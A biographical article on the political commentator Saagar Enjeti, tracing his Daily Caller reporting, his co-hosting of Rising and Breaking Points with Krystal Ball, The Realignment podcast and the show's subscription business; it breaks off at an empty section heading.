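# Saagar Enjeti: his career from the Daily Caller to Breaking Points

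## Education, the Daily Caller and The Realignment podcast

Saagar Enjeti (born 1992) is an American political commentator of the populist right. He hosts Breaking Points, a news show on video and podcast, with the left-wing commentator Krystal Ball. In early 2018 he was covering the White House for the Daily Caller, a conservative news site that Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, had co-founded. He and Ball launched Breaking Points in June 2021 with no newspaper or network behind it, and it soon had a large audience.

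Ball, who is about ten years older than Enjeti, ran for Congress in Virginia as a Democrat in 2010 and lost. She later became a host on the liberal cable channel MSNBC. According to *Saagar Enjeti Rising*, a 2020 profile in The American Conservative, she fitted awkwardly into a liberal establishment that was waiting for Hillary Clinton to become president, and she supported Bernie Sanders in 2020.

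Enjeti and Ball call their positions populist right and populist left, respectively. The populist right consists of conservatives who set working-class voters against business, media and government elites, and who favour immigration limits and state action in the economy. The populist left consists of progressives who direct the same hostility to elites at corporate power and the leadership of the Democratic Party. The Wire's *The American 'Populist Right' After Trump* describes Enjeti as a social conservative and fiscal liberal, and Ball as an avowed socialist. Enjeti also often uses the word "realignment" for the claim that US parties are re-sorting by education and class, with working-class voters moving to the Republicans.

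### Training and first posts

Enjeti earned a bachelor's degree in economics at George Washington University in 2014 and a master's in security studies at Georgetown in 2018. He told The American Conservative why he had gone into foreign policy: "Domestic politics was just boring. Second term Obama, there was just nothing happening." In graduate school he read Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis that explains government action partly by the routines of organisations and the bargaining between officials. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2024, he drew from it the lesson that Washington's institutions perpetuate themselves, and that only a great shock or an extraordinary individual changes much. In the same conversation he called Trump the most transformative figure in American politics since Franklin Roosevelt.

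Enjeti says he got into the Daily Caller by cold-emailing someone there who distantly knew a friend of his. His first role there is less clear. The Steamboat Institute, a conservative foundation that later gave him a fellowship, lists him in its biography *Saagar Enjeti* both as the site's White House correspondent and as foreign affairs correspondent for its nonprofit arm, the Daily Caller News Foundation, but gives no dates for either role.

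The foreign affairs post probably came first. Kaitlan Collins covered the White House from January 2017, according to Adweek's *Kaitlan Collins Joins CNN from The Daily Caller*. When she left that year, the site promoted Alex Pfeiffer, Maxwell Tani reported in *Daily Caller promotes youngest reporter to top White House job*. Enjeti therefore most likely took over between Pfeiffer's promotion and February 2018, when he already had the title. An old LinkedIn text of his, preserved in Grabien's *Saagar Enjeti* entry, describes a national security and political writer who was still studying for a master's. This is consistent with that order but doesn't prove it, because he didn't finish the degree until 2018.

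### Covering the White House

White House correspondents attend the press secretary's briefings, seek news from the press office, and question the president when the president allows it. Enjeti, then 25, described the chaos behind the scenes of the briefings in *Behind The Cameras Of White House Press Briefings, CPAC, And DACA*, a February 2018 radio interview with The Federalist. He also discussed Mona Charen, a conservative columnist who had just criticised her own side at CPAC, the conservative movement's annual conference. He thought much of her criticism was fair, but said she was "wholesale against Trumpism", which he took to include opposing economic nationalism.

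His best-known question came on 30 July 2018, at Trump's joint press conference with the Italian prime minister, Giuseppe Conte. Only a few reporters get to ask questions at these events, and Trump called on Enjeti first, according to the White House transcript. Trump had just said he would have "no problem doing a shutdown" over border security. Enjeti asked whether he would really close the government in September unless he got the full $25 billion for the border wall and his other immigration priorities, or whether he was leaving room to negotiate. Trump said that he always left room and that he would also be willing to close the government. When Enjeti asked whether the $25 billion was a red line, Trump answered, "I have no red line." Enjeti then asked Conte about American commentators' belief that Trump had damaged relations with the G7 and NATO.

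The questioning was competent and pressed Trump to say how firm a vague threat was. The threat mattered because a dispute over border wall funding closed much of the government for 35 days starting that December.

Ken Dilanian of NBC called the Daily Caller part of "Trump's pet media" and suggested that Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, would be next. Mediaite's *NBC Reporter Takes a Shot at Trump’s ‘Pet Media’* (2018) gathered the replies from other journalists. Trey Yingst wrote that Enjeti was well respected on the beat, and Andrew Kaczynski wrote that complaints about him never dealt with the substance of his questions. Mediaite accepted that the Daily Caller's coverage of Trump was mainly friendly, and added that the site had published or hired many white supremacists. Dilanian was objecting to the kind of outlet a president rewards, and he had some grounds. Collins, while at the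 Daily Caller, had been one of two American reporters Trump called on at his February 2017 news conference with the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Enjeti's defenders were judging the question he asked, and they were right about it.

On the same Monday he was a guest on Rising, a daily web news show that Ball already co-hosted for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. The previous Wednesday, the White House had barred Collins, by then at CNN, from an event. Tess Bonn reported for The Hill that Enjeti played down any threat to press freedom. "I can walk right into Sarah Sanders' office," he said of the press secretary, adding that anyone who had supposedly lost access could too. But he called the administration's phrase "enemy of the people" divisive. His defence missed part of the complaint, because access to the press office does not help a reporter whom the White House has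 barred from an event.

Six months later, on 31 January 2019, he and Vince Coglianese, the Daily Caller's editor-in-chief, interviewed President Trump at greater length. The transcript, The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Saagar Enjeti and Vince Coglianese of The Daily Caller* (2019), attributes every question to the Daily Caller, so it doesn't show which ones Enjeti asked.

The interviewers' hard questions challenged Trump from the right. They asked how big an obstacle to the wall Paul Ryan, the former Republican House speaker, had been, and whether Ryan had "played" him. They also asked how far Trump would go in giving legal status to immigrants who came to the country as children, and whether he would push tariffs if a deal with China did not protect intellectual property. Trump made news by denying a report that his White House had agreed to give Democrats a say over seats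 on a federal appeals court, and he promised not to do it. Other questions were leading, such as whether the Democratic Party had "a crisis of bigotry" and whether Trump felt he had won his fight with football players who knelt during the anthem. Neither interviewer objected when Trump claimed that China was paying the tariffs, which American importers pay. According to Hidden Forces' *Is America Undergoing a Narrative Reset or a Realignment?*, Enjeti interviewed Trump four times in all.

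### Away from the house line

By the autumn of 2018 Enjeti was directing much of his scorn at Republicans. That September The New York Times ran an essay by an anonymous official who deplored Trump's character and his "anti-trade" impulses while praising deregulation and tax reform. Enjeti returned to Rising to attack it. He said the essay "screams Republican elite", according to Bonn, in *NY Times op-ed ‘screams Republican elite’ who ‘sold their soul’*, and guessed from its economic views that the writer was an acolyte of Paul Ryan and Mitt Romney. The guess was not far off, since the writer turned out to be Miles Taylor, a Homeland Security official who had earlier worked for House Republicans.

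The American Conservative describes a gradual separation in which Enjeti "began cutting away from the sometimes derivatively conservative nature of the site", built a more intellectual persona online, and committed fully to realignment. The profile names no article or date that marks a break, and the magazine itself sympathizes with the nationalist turn it was describing. His remarks from 2018 suggest that he disagreed with standard conservatism over economics and the party's leadership, but hardly at all over Trump. He also did not break with Carlson, whom the profile calls his putative mentor. Carlson's show was the only one besides his own that he liked to appear on.

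In 2019 The Hill hired him to host Rising with Ball. He became a Tony Blankley Fellow of the Steamboat Institute for 2019–20, along with Amber Athey, who by then had the White House job at the Daily Caller. The Steamboat Institute's *Behind the Scenes with Two White House Correspondents* lists him then as chief White House correspondent for The Hill.

### The Realignment

The podcast feed for *The Realignment* starts on 29 July 2019, according to Pod Engine's listing. Enjeti and his co-host, Marshall Kosloff, a former researcher for the PBS interview show Firing Line, were both media fellows at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The institute's press release, *Hudson Announces Launch of New Podcast and Media Fellows* (2019), said that Trump's election, populist revolts across Europe and an "aggressive and unapologetic China" had together upset settled opinion about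 security, economics, technology and the role of government, and that the hosts would explore what was replacing it.

Their first guest was J.D. Vance, who was then a venture capitalist and bestselling memoirist and has been vice president since January 2025. They asked him whether letting China into the World Trade Organization had been a mistake, how conservatives should approach the free market, and what it meant to be an American nationalist in 2019. Vance compared China to Germany in the mid-1930s and thought China was more dangerous because it was larger and more ambitious. For the second episode, they booked George Will, a conservative columnist of the older free-market school, and asked him about the idea of a national economic strategy built on manufacturing.

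The hosts continued to interview guests from both the left and the right. In September 2019 they debated socialism with Bhaskar Sunkara, the founder of the left-wing magazine Jacobin, and they aired the episode again as Hudson Institute's *The Realignment Ep. 37 Re-Up* (2019). A month after the debate, they went to Capitol Hill to interview Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. They titled his episode "Realignment Senator", which shows that they saw him as the new kind of politician.

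On 21 January 2020 they taped the first episode of their second season before a live audience, with Vance and Michael Lind as guests. Lind had just published *The New Class War*, which argues that university-educated managers have come to dominate the economy, government and culture, while working people have lost the unions, churches and local parties that once gave them bargaining power. The event was called "The New Class Warfare", according to Hudson Institute's *Saagar Enjeti* page. Three episodes later, Ball came on and made the case for the populist left alongside Enjeti's for the right, according to Enjeti and Kosloff's *The Realignment Ep. 24*. The podcast later gained other backers, including the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, and the Hewlett Foundation's Economy and Society Initiative, according to Hidden Forces.

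### The thesis in 2024

In 2019 the podcast was mostly about ideas that policymakers were abandoning. Enjeti talked about voters instead when he restated the thesis to Fridman in December 2024, a month after Trump beat Kamala Harris.

He started with causes that did not require a realignment. Governing parties had been losing around the world, Joe Biden was old and unpopular, and inflation was high. Another cause was immigration, which Enjeti had named before the election as the issue that would decide a Trump victory. Almost any opposition candidate could have benefited from these conditions.

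The white working class moved toward Trump in 2016. By 2024, as Enjeti saw it, Trump had added workers of other races, and race had become a weaker guide to how a person voted. His best evidence was that Trump had beaten Harris among Latino men. George W. Bush had once surprised people by winning some 40 percent of Latinos. Enjeti argued that whether a person had gone to a four-year college had become a stronger predictor of their vote.

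He was right about the direction of the shift but exaggerated its size. He put the Democrats' old share among Asian and Latino voters at 80 or 90 percent, but 2016 exit polls showed about two-thirds for both groups. Black voters, another of the old Democratic blocs he named, still backed Harris by a wide margin.

A degree matters in this account because of the life that follows it. Enjeti relied on Charles Murray's *Coming Apart*, which describes how graduates move to different places, marry each other and watch different television. Murray's accompanying quiz includes a question about what the word "Branson" brings to mind. People inside the graduate bubble think of Richard Branson, while those outside it think of Branson, Missouri, a resort town for country music. Enjeti immediately thought of Richard Branson, then realised that this placed him inside the bubble.

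To explain how difference turned into resentment, Enjeti drew on Jim Webb's *Born Fighting*, a history of the Scots-Irish in America. He argued that affirmative action, as personnel departments applied it, left many white workers feeling that the professional class discriminated against them. This argument explains white voters better than it explains the Latino men who are his strongest example for 2024. For workers of all races, he offered the vaguer explanation that they felt Democrats sneered at them and did not understand their lives.

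Fridman asked whether the election had become a kind of class struggle. "I won't go that far," Enjeti said, because the phrase implies that people divide along economic lines. He granted that the numbers could be read that way, since Harris had won households with incomes above $100,000 and Trump those below. But he thought income was a proxy for the real divide, which was education and the culture around it. He may be correct, but household income figures aren't enough to show it, since graduates also tend to earn more. A fair test would compare the votes of well-paid workers without degrees with those of badly paid graduates, and he did not offer one. His position is also closer to the "class warfare" of the 2020 taping than it sounds, because Lind also defines classes largely by credentials.

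Enjeti said Trump had realigned American politics "really forever". Within a few minutes he was more cautious, and more convincing, about how long the new alignment would last, mentioning a book he keeps on his shelf as a warning. In it, the Democratic strategist James Carville forecast forty more years of Democratic success after Barack Obama's win in 2008.

### Leaving the podcast

Fridman introduced him in that interview as co-host of *The Realignment*, though his role may already have been shrinking. In May 2024, according to Chartable's *The Realignment* listing, Kosloff conducted a guest interview alone, while Enjeti joined him for a weekend question-and-answer series. The April 2025 episodes in Pod Engine's listing and a December 2025 episode in Moon FM's *The Realignment* feed mention only Kosloff. The notes to a 2026 episode in Metacast's *The Realignment* feed call Kosloff "the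 Realignment host". Enjeti is now a former host, but the month he left is undocumented, and the podcast's standard description continued to name both men.

The Realignment also has a Substack newsletter. The notes to those episodes from December 2025 and 2026 link to it without naming its writers, and Enjeti has no documented articles in it.

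## Rising and The Populist's Guide to 2020, 2019–2021

The Hill launched Rising on 13 June 2018, with Ball hosting from the left and Buck Sexton, a radio host and former CIA officer, from the right. Ball, who joined first, told Paste in early 2020 that The Hill had insisted on a left/right show, and that she had wanted a lot of creative control and some say over who the conservative would be. Sexton stayed for a year. Enjeti replaced him in mid-2019, according to The Daily Beast's *Two Hosts Exit The Hill’s Popular Web Show ‘Rising’* (2022), and the programme became Rising with Krystal & Saagar. Ball wanted the new movements on the left and right to talk to each other, and Enjeti, who was about to start a podcast on the realignment, suited that plan.

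### How the show worked

Rising looked like breakfast television. The hosts sat behind a desk, and the show opened with what Ball called "chirpy morning music". She thought the polish gave mainstream credibility to a view sceptical of power. *The Other Populist Media* (Higdon and Lyons, 2022), a study of left-wing online shows, describes about eight segments a day, each five to ten minutes long. Some were interviews or panels. In others, a host gave a "radar", a recorded monologue that usually made three or four points about a news story, and then discussed it with the other host.

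The Hill posted the segments to YouTube as separate clips, so a viewer could watch a single monologue. Enjeti told The American Conservative that a YouTube show has to keep producing or the site's algorithm stops promoting it.

The two hosts shared some targets among prominent Democrats. In an episode from early December 2019, when Joe Biden was touring Iowa by bus under the slogan "No Malarkey", the Rising crew mocked him as a corrupt dinosaur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No #Bernieblackout here* (2019). They also snickered at John Kerry, the 2004 Democratic nominee, whose joke about *Gone with the Wind* had fallen flat with an Iowa crowd. Pete Buttigieg, the mayor of South Bend, Indiana, was another favourite target, and in one segment Ball accused him of "shady, big-money politics".

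Ball had an obvious reason to attack Biden and Buttigieg, who stood between Sanders and the nomination. Enjeti supported Trump and opposed socialism, so he could attack the same men as members of a failed establishment without hurting any candidate he wanted to win. The timing also helped, because Trump had no serious Republican challenger and the Democratic primary was the contest worth covering every morning.

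### Candidates and audience

The hosts rarely criticised Sanders, and they were nearly as warm towards Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur whose campaign promised every adult $1,000 a month. When Yang boycotted MSNBC in November 2019 over its treatment of him, Ball said her old network had "officially lost the left". Karthik Purushothaman, reviewing Enjeti's politics for The Wire in February 2021, thought Rising had been right to cover both men favourably while cable news was hostile to them.

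Its best-known fan was Joe Rogan, whose podcast then had about 190 million downloads a month. He said on air that he followed Ball and Enjeti for his news. A New York Times column from March 2020, reprinted in the NZ Herald, listed admirers as politically different as the left-wing journalist Glenn Greenwald and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

In December 2019 the Los Angeles Times put Rising's average audience at 600,000 viewers a day. The Hill's YouTube channel averaged 1.48 million views a day in October 2020, but that number includes the channel's other videos. It is also a count of views, so a person who watched four clips added four to the total. The two figures therefore can't show how fast Rising's audience grew.

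Watch time is more informative, and according to the NZ Herald column it came to more than 3.4 million hours in a month. If the daily audience was still about 600,000, each viewer watched for around 11 minutes a day, or one or two clips. Subscriptions grew quickly. Siman (2020), in *Let's Crush the Woke Plutonomy*, an admiring review and interview, reported 300,000 subscribers in February 2020, and by October The Hill's channel had about 1.2 million.

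Enjeti said the show's biggest group of viewers was aged 25 to 35. Ball had worried that it would reach only "hipsters in Brooklyn", but she told Paste that many of the union members she had met that week were watching. Her account suggests that some viewers were working class, but it doesn't show what share of the audience they made up.

### The sponsored Giuliani interview

In the summer of 2019, as he was moving into the job, Enjeti interviewed Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, about his work with the National Council of Resistance of Iran. The council is the political front of the MEK, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government and that the United States listed as a terrorist organisation until 2012. Giuliani had earned large sums from his association with it. The interview was apparently the ninth part of a series that Sexton had started and otherwise hosted,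 which The Hill labelled "sponsored content". In his profile for The American Conservative, Curt Mills said this "isn't a nice look".

Enjeti had inherited the series, and viewers could see from the label that someone had paid for it. Mills was still right to question it, because a sponsor was paying for an interview with a man who had taken money from the cause under discussion, and Enjeti was soon arguing in his monologues that money corrupts big media companies' coverage. The profile doesn't name the sponsor or include comment from Enjeti on the interview.

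### The book

Strong Arm Press listed *The Populist's Guide to 2020: A New Right and New Left Are Rising* in January 2020 and released it on 8 February. Ball and Enjeti called it "an anthology of our most foundational commentaries", with new material to tie them together, according to The Federalist's *Saagar Enjeti On The Populist’s Guide To 2020* (2020). Siman counted 39 essays, 20 by Ball and 19 by Enjeti, all of which had aired on Rising between July 2019 and January 2020. Ball and Enjeti grouped them under the headings "Core Rot", "Media", "Identity" and "Theories of Change", and wrote a joint introduction to each part.

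Enjeti's essays attacked his own side as well as the Democrats. Leonard Polletta, a former union lawyer, summarises them in Portside's article *The Populist's Guide to 2020*. Enjeti argued that libertarians and big business had captured the Republican Party. He also criticised "woke corporatists", companies that advertise their commitment to racial and sexual equality while moving industrial jobs abroad. In one essay he contrasted Elizabeth Warren's retreat on universal government health insurance with her promise to wear a pink Planned Parenthood scarf at her inauguration. In "My Dire Warning for the American Right" he cited polling in which almost half the public wanted to burn the country's institutions to the ground, and told conservatives to ask how Washington had caused this.

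He told Siman he thought companies had found that they could "buy off key elements of the left" by sponsoring work on race, and that nobody then held them accountable for the damage they had done to workers. His example was the 1619 Project, a New York Times series on slavery and its legacy. He argued that someone who believes race is the main division in America will see nothing wrong with taking a corporation's money, and he did not accuse Nikole Hannah-Jones, the project's founder, of selling out. This account of the incentives is plausible, but he named no critic who had gone quiet after being paid.

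Enjeti wrote that corporate and oligarchical control of news organisations leads them to protect powerful people and chase stories that titillate affluent readers. According to a passage in the book, quoted without its author's name in Goodreads' *The Populist's Guide to 2020 Quotes*, when Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million he was really buying the right to stop the paper from investigating Amazon. That claim is false as it stands, because the Post has reported critically on Amazon under Bezos's ownership, including a 2021 analysis of injury rates in Amazon's warehouses.

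Ball's explanation of media bias, which drew on her time at MSNBC, was subtler. She attributed the bias to news organisations' natural defence mechanisms, which favour people whose agendas don't threaten them, rather than to a conspiracy. Her example was the trouble Ronan Farrow had at NBC while investigating the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Her other essays dealt with falling life expectancy, opioids and the loss of union jobs. She blamed much of this on the Democrats, who had voted to add $80 billion to the military budget while impeaching Trump, and she thought they had no standing left to make a moral case against him.

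Enjeti and Krystal Ball agreed most on class. They used "plutonomy", a term Citigroup analysts had made familiar in 2005, for an economy in which the rich drive most of the growth and receive most of its benefits. They accepted that bigotry was real, but called identity politics "the sop thrown to working class people to keep them in line". Both admired Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and both thought Barack Obama had wasted the chance the financial crisis gave him to shift power away from business.

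They disagreed about who could do better. Ball thought Sanders could, because he wanted to rebuild the Democratic Party around the working class. Enjeti doubted this would work. He told Paste that to get anything done in Washington, Sanders would have to humour the corporate media and the "identitarian left", and that this risked "the same Faustian bargain that Trump made". He meant that Trump, lacking qualified populists to staff his government, had filled it with establishment Republicans and ended up with a tax cut as his main achievement. Enjeti said the populist right had "a very long way to go".

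Enjeti's admission that his movement barely existed was candid for a Trump supporter, and it left the book lopsided, because Ball had both a candidate and a programme. Polletta thought both authors saw Sanders's campaign as the one that represented working-class politics. Dustin Guastella, who worked for the Teamsters union, reviewed the book that February in Jacobin's *The Populist Pundits* (2020). He found it a powerful rebuke to liberal elitism but concluded that only one of its authors had the solutions, which must mean Ball, since Jacobin is a socialist magazine.

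### What Enjeti stood for in 2020

In interviews, Enjeti argued that government should break up or restrain companies that dominate their markets, because he thought excessive concentration made the economy unstable. He also wanted the state to guarantee a minimum of heavy industry at home, and he was wary of China's rise. The politicians he praised to Paste each shared some of these views. Tom Cotton had been warning about China and trade for years, Marco Rubio was rethinking conservative economics, and Josh Hawley was "kind of the new right senator". Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, combined limits on immigration with higher pay for teachers and protection for the Everglades.

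He also favoured a pause in immigration, citing national cohesion in the profile in The American Conservative but wages on Rising. In the Rising exchange, which Néstor de Buen describes in Merion West, Enjeti argued that Sanders had in effect accepted open borders, which would drive down American workers' pay. Ball answered that there was no empirical evidence for this and that such arguments were often a cover for chauvinism or racism. Enjeti replied that his case was purely economic and that he wanted nothing to do with anyone who argued from race or culture.

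Neither was quite right. Most economists find that immigration has small effects on average wages, but some, notably George Borjas, find that it lowers the pay of workers who didn't finish high school. National cohesion is a cultural argument, though not necessarily a racial one, so Enjeti can't have believed both that his case was purely economic and that cohesion was a reason for a pause.

Mills thought Enjeti's campaign against cannabis was partly a joke, but Enjeti did reject the common assumption that the drug is harmless. Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, took the campaign seriously and wrote that Enjeti wanted the government to crack down on users. Enjeti isn't religious, so his social conservatism didn't rest on faith.

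He was more hawkish on foreign policy than many populists. On 3 January 2020, just after Trump ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the hosts brought on an official from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on Iran. Enjeti suggested that it might have been wiser to kill Soleimani in 2007. Mills, who wanted the United States out of the Middle East, was disappointed.

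### The argument with the left

Robinson made the most sustained attack on the book. He began on 18 June 2020 with *Isn't "Right-Wing Populism" Just Fascism?* (2020). Ball answered him on air, and two days after his first article he followed it with *Debating The Right Versus Collaborating With Them* (2020) in Current Affairs. He objected to the idea that left and right populism were two halves of one working-class uprising, and asked who the right-wing populists were and what they had done for workers. He argued that Trump had given the rich an enormous tax cut and that Hawley, one of Enjeti's examples, had opposed raising Missouri's minimum wage to $12 by 2023.

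Robinson admitted that he agreed with 80 percent of what Enjeti said in the book. He said this was because *The Populist's Guide to 2020* mostly covered subjects on which Enjeti and his co-author agreed, such as the media and corporate Democrats, and because they had deliberately avoided immigration, climate change and racism. He compared this to a socialist and a fascist who meet in a bar and get on well until the fascist brings up the ethnic majority.

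Ball replied that the left gains nothing by isolating itself and refusing to engage. She said that she and Enjeti argued fiercely, for example over the use of military force against protesters that summer. She also pointed to cooperation between left and right in Congress, where Sanders had joined the Republican senator Mike Lee to try to end American involvement in the war in Yemen and had worked with Ron Paul on a bill to audit the Federal Reserve.

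Robinson did not object to cooperation on a single bill, of which these are good examples, and he had debated Enjeti on Rising himself. He objected that the book made the two sides look closer than they were, and Ball's examples don't answer that. Enjeti's admission to Paste months earlier strengthens Robinson's case. If the populist right still lacked people and policies, Ball and Enjeti should not have presented it as the equal partner of a left that had, by Enjeti's estimate, been organising for 20 years. Ball was careful with the label, telling Balu (2020) in October 2020, in *Meeting Krystal Ball*, that her co-host was "what he describes as a right populist".

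Robinson's criticism of the show itself was weaker. He noted that The Hill's owner was a close friend of Trump and thought the owner would be less likely to air Rising if it were significantly hurting the president, but he had no example of interference. He also feared that left-wing viewers would come to find nationalists acceptable. De Buen answered in Merion West that the show might just as well persuade conservative viewers to adopt Ball's views on immigration. He added that Ball had plainly challenged her co-host in the immigration segment. Nobody in the dispute had evidence of what viewers came to believe.

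A month later, *From the Socialism of Fools to Social Democracy in One Country* (2020), in another socialist journal, Spectre, argued that the hosts blamed bankers and elites for what capitalism does as a system. "The socialism of fools" is an old name for antisemitism. The article explicitly cleared the hosts of antisemitism but argued that talk of bankers shipping jobs abroad is uncomfortably close to conspiracy theories about Jewish financiers. That comparison puts a lot of weight on a common complaint about offshoring, which many trade unionists share.

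Academic research gives some support to the view that Rising was harder on the left than on the right. Higdon and Lyons coded nearly 200 episodes of seven shows from June 2019 to January 2021. They found that the hosts spent more time chiding people and organisations on the left than on the right, and that most of the content wasn't about policy. But the finding combines all seven shows, and Rising was the only one with a regular conservative host. The period also included a long Democratic primary, when any political show would have talked more about Democrats.

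### How the predictions turned out

The publisher promised "stunning predictions" in its description of *The Populist's Guide to 2020*, which Goodreads reproduces. The first setback came on 11 February, three days after the book's release, when Yang dropped out. One of the essays had called his candidacy the beginning of a new age.

Sanders did better for a while, winning the most votes in Iowa, New Hampshire and Nevada. Enjeti told Paste he was completely sure that if no candidate had a majority by the convention, the party establishment would try to take the nomination away from Sanders. But Biden won South Carolina on 29 February, Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar quit and endorsed him, and he carried 10 of the 14 states that voted on 3 March. The endorsements look like the establishment uniting against Sanders as Enjeti expected, but voters defeated Sanders. On 10 March Biden won every county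 in Michigan, a heavily working-class state that Sanders had carried in 2016. Sanders withdrew on 8 April, before the convention, and eight days later Tobias Hoonhout discussed the book in National Review under the headline "Progressive Populism's Dashed Hopes".

The book's boldest forecast was that Biden would run a "Hillary Clinton 2.0" campaign, Trump would cast him as a corrupt tool of the establishment, and Biden would probably lose the general election. Biden won by about seven million votes. Still, the forecast was not foolish, because he needed at least one of Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin for a majority in the Electoral College, and his combined lead in those states was only about 43,000 votes. Trump also gained among Latino voters, which fits the realignment thesis better than the rest of the result does.

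In the same interview with Paste, Enjeti thought it very plausible that an establishment Republican would win the 2024 nomination by claiming tax cuts and deregulation as Trump's legacy. Trump won the nomination himself, beating DeSantis among others, and later made Rubio secretary of state. Enjeti had understood how easily conventional Republicans could work under Trump's name, but he underestimated Trump's personal hold on the party. His list of the new right's leaders also left out Vance, the first guest on his own podcast, who did not yet hold any office.

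The show kept its audience despite all this. Cockburn wrote in the Spectator column *The fall of Rising* that The Hill's subscriber count had "ballooned" while the pair hosted. On 28 May 2021, the two hosts announced that they were leaving to go independent.

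## Breaking Points as an independent business, 2021–2026

### Leaving The Hill

Ball and Enjeti announced their departure on a Friday, and The Hill soon deleted their goodbye video from its YouTube channel without explanation. Cockburn suspected the reason was the comments, where many viewers were promising to unsubscribe. The next Tuesday the pair released their own video, saying they wanted to try independent media and support themselves through subscriptions. They didn't discuss their contracts. Elsewhere they complained about the bureaucracy and subtle pressure of working under a corporate owner.

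Cockburn's unnamed source was harsher, calling The Hill "controlling" and saying that upper management often vetoed guests and topics. The source also said that management's attempts to undermine the hosts led to a series of contract disputes. A major grievance was that the hosts couldn't talk about their own podcasts, including Enjeti's The Realignment, on Rising.

The two accounts are compatible, but the source named no vetoed guest or topic. Robinson's suspicion that The Hill's owner shaped the show's politics therefore remains unproven, and the quarrel over the podcasts was an ordinary commercial dispute. Enjeti's most specific complaint on the record is about segment length. In *Breaking Points Host Saagar Enjeti*, an April 2024 podcast interview, he told Auren Hoffman that Rising's managers insisted on eight-minute segments. He thought this made no sense on the internet, where he had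 happily watched videos about the Romanovs that ran for more than five hours.

Breaking Points launched on YouTube on 7 June 2021 and had 285,000 free subscribers there by 11 June. Within a month it had nearly half a million, according to Axios' *Corporate media backlash fuels new upstarts*, and ranked second among podcasts, behind one co-hosted by Buck Sexton, whom Enjeti had replaced at Rising.

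Enjeti said of the old show, "People weren't coming to it because it said 'The Hill' on the top." The new channel gained 285,000 followers in four days, which supports his claim, because that many people wouldn't have followed so quickly unless they already knew the hosts. But he and Ball had built that following in a studio The Hill paid for. They also had help from Joe Rogan, and Enjeti told Axios he didn't think he would be where he was without Rogan.

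### Who pays for it

Most of the show's income comes from premium subscribers, who pay it directly. They get the uncut show an hour early and without advertisements, according to TuneIn's *Breaking Points with Krystal and Saagar*. They can also put questions to the hosts, and only they can watch the second half of each Friday show. Everyone else can watch free clips or listen to the podcast with advertisements.

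The hosts sold these memberships through Supercast, a company that runs paid podcast feeds, and offered them by the month, by the year or for life. Supercast's promotional case study is titled *10,000 paying subscribers in 2 days* (2021), but the company later said it took five days. Supercast credits the lifetime memberships with giving the hosts the confidence to hire a full production team. The show gets all the cash from a lifetime membership at once, then owes that member episodes for as long as the show exists.

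Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, gave the fullest description of the early business in *The Rise of the Internet's Creative Middle Class*, a podcast episode about an article he had written for The New Yorker in June 2022. He had visited the show's leased studio in downtown Washington, which had a $60,000 camera system and a control room. The show used eight hourly contractors, compared with The Hill's full-time staff of 30. Breaking Points cost around $1 million a year to run and had roughly 10,000 paying subscribers.

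To cover $1 million, each of those 10,000 people would have had to pay $100 a year, or about $8.33 a month. The show would have needed about 8,300 subscribers at $10 a month, or nearly 16,700 at $5. These estimates leave out card fees and Supercast's share, and they treat lifetime members as if they paid every year. Even so, the paying audience could be tiny compared with the free one. By that September, the channel's YouTube subscribers numbered more than 80 times Newport's 10,000.

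Newport chose the show because it seemed to support the argument of "1,000 True Fans", a 2008 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly argued that an artist with a thousand supporters, each paying $100 a year, could earn a middle-class living online. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of Silicon Valley, asked at the time where these artists were, and Kelly's readers could find hardly any. Newport thinks such artists have appeared since, partly because Netflix and newspaper paywalls got people used to paying for things online.

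Breaking Points is an awkward example of this. Kelly had asked his readers for musicians with no ties to old media, but Ball had worked at MSNBC and both hosts had just left The Hill. When someone put a similar objection to Newport, he agreed that talent, timing and luck still mattered. He said many more people now had a chance, though.

The hosts paid themselves about what they had earned at The Hill. They had no interest in raising venture capital to build a podcast network and sell it, and Ball told Newport that she wanted to get away from big offices and managing staff. But the show grew, and by April 2024 it had 15 to almost 20 people working on it, according to Enjeti. He told Hoffman that he spent as much time on the business as on the news.

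He described the income as a three-legged stool of subscriptions, podcast advertising and YouTube advertising, though the YouTube advertising was "not enough to pay the bills". Some of the podcast advertising is programmatic, meaning that software sells the slots automatically. In May 2023, Semafor's *Elite podcasts struggle while the podcast masses thrive* cited Breaking Points as a show that had done well from programmatic advertising while some of the country's most popular podcasts were struggling to sell their slots.

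Hoffman said that friends of his with paid newsletters and podcasts had complained that their angrier work gained subscribers, while their more nuanced work sometimes lost them. They could see from their income what they were being pushed to write. Enjeti answered that this was why a business needs several sources of income, so that it can take a temporary loss in one. Having several sources is good protection if YouTube cuts its rates, but it helps less with the problem Hoffman described, because the same audience supplies all three kinds of income, and advertisers also pay more for an episode that more people click on.

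### From Supercast to Rumble and back

In May 2024 the paid tier moved to Locals, the subscription service of the video site Rumble. Rumble (2024) presents itself as a defender of free speech, and Ball gave that as the reason for choosing it. Premium members could still listen through Apple Podcasts or Spotify. The show was still posting premium episodes on Locals in January 2026. Later that year it went back to Supercast, which Ball said felt "like returning home", and added a newsletter for members.

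By then Supercast had a new owner, Red Seat Ventures, which is part of Fox Corporation. The hosts had told visitors to the Breaking Points page on Locals that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC were "ripping us apart and making millions of dollars doing it", and that no "soulless billionaires or corporations" backed their show. There is no sign that Fox has any say over what they broadcast, and they have already shown that they can leave Supercast. But it is harder for them to repeat that sales pitch now that Fox News's parent company also owns the service that handles their subscriptions.

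Breaking Points has no known publication on Substack, a newsletter platform used by many independent journalists. The nearest equivalent was an offer in *Why subscribe?* by Ryan Grim, a colleague, of early access to the full Wednesday show for subscribers to his personal Substack. A Substack that Reletter lists as *Breaking Points Newsletter* carries satirical essays about centrists and technology billionaires, but it doesn't mention the hosts and appears to be unconnected to the show.

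### Hosts and audience

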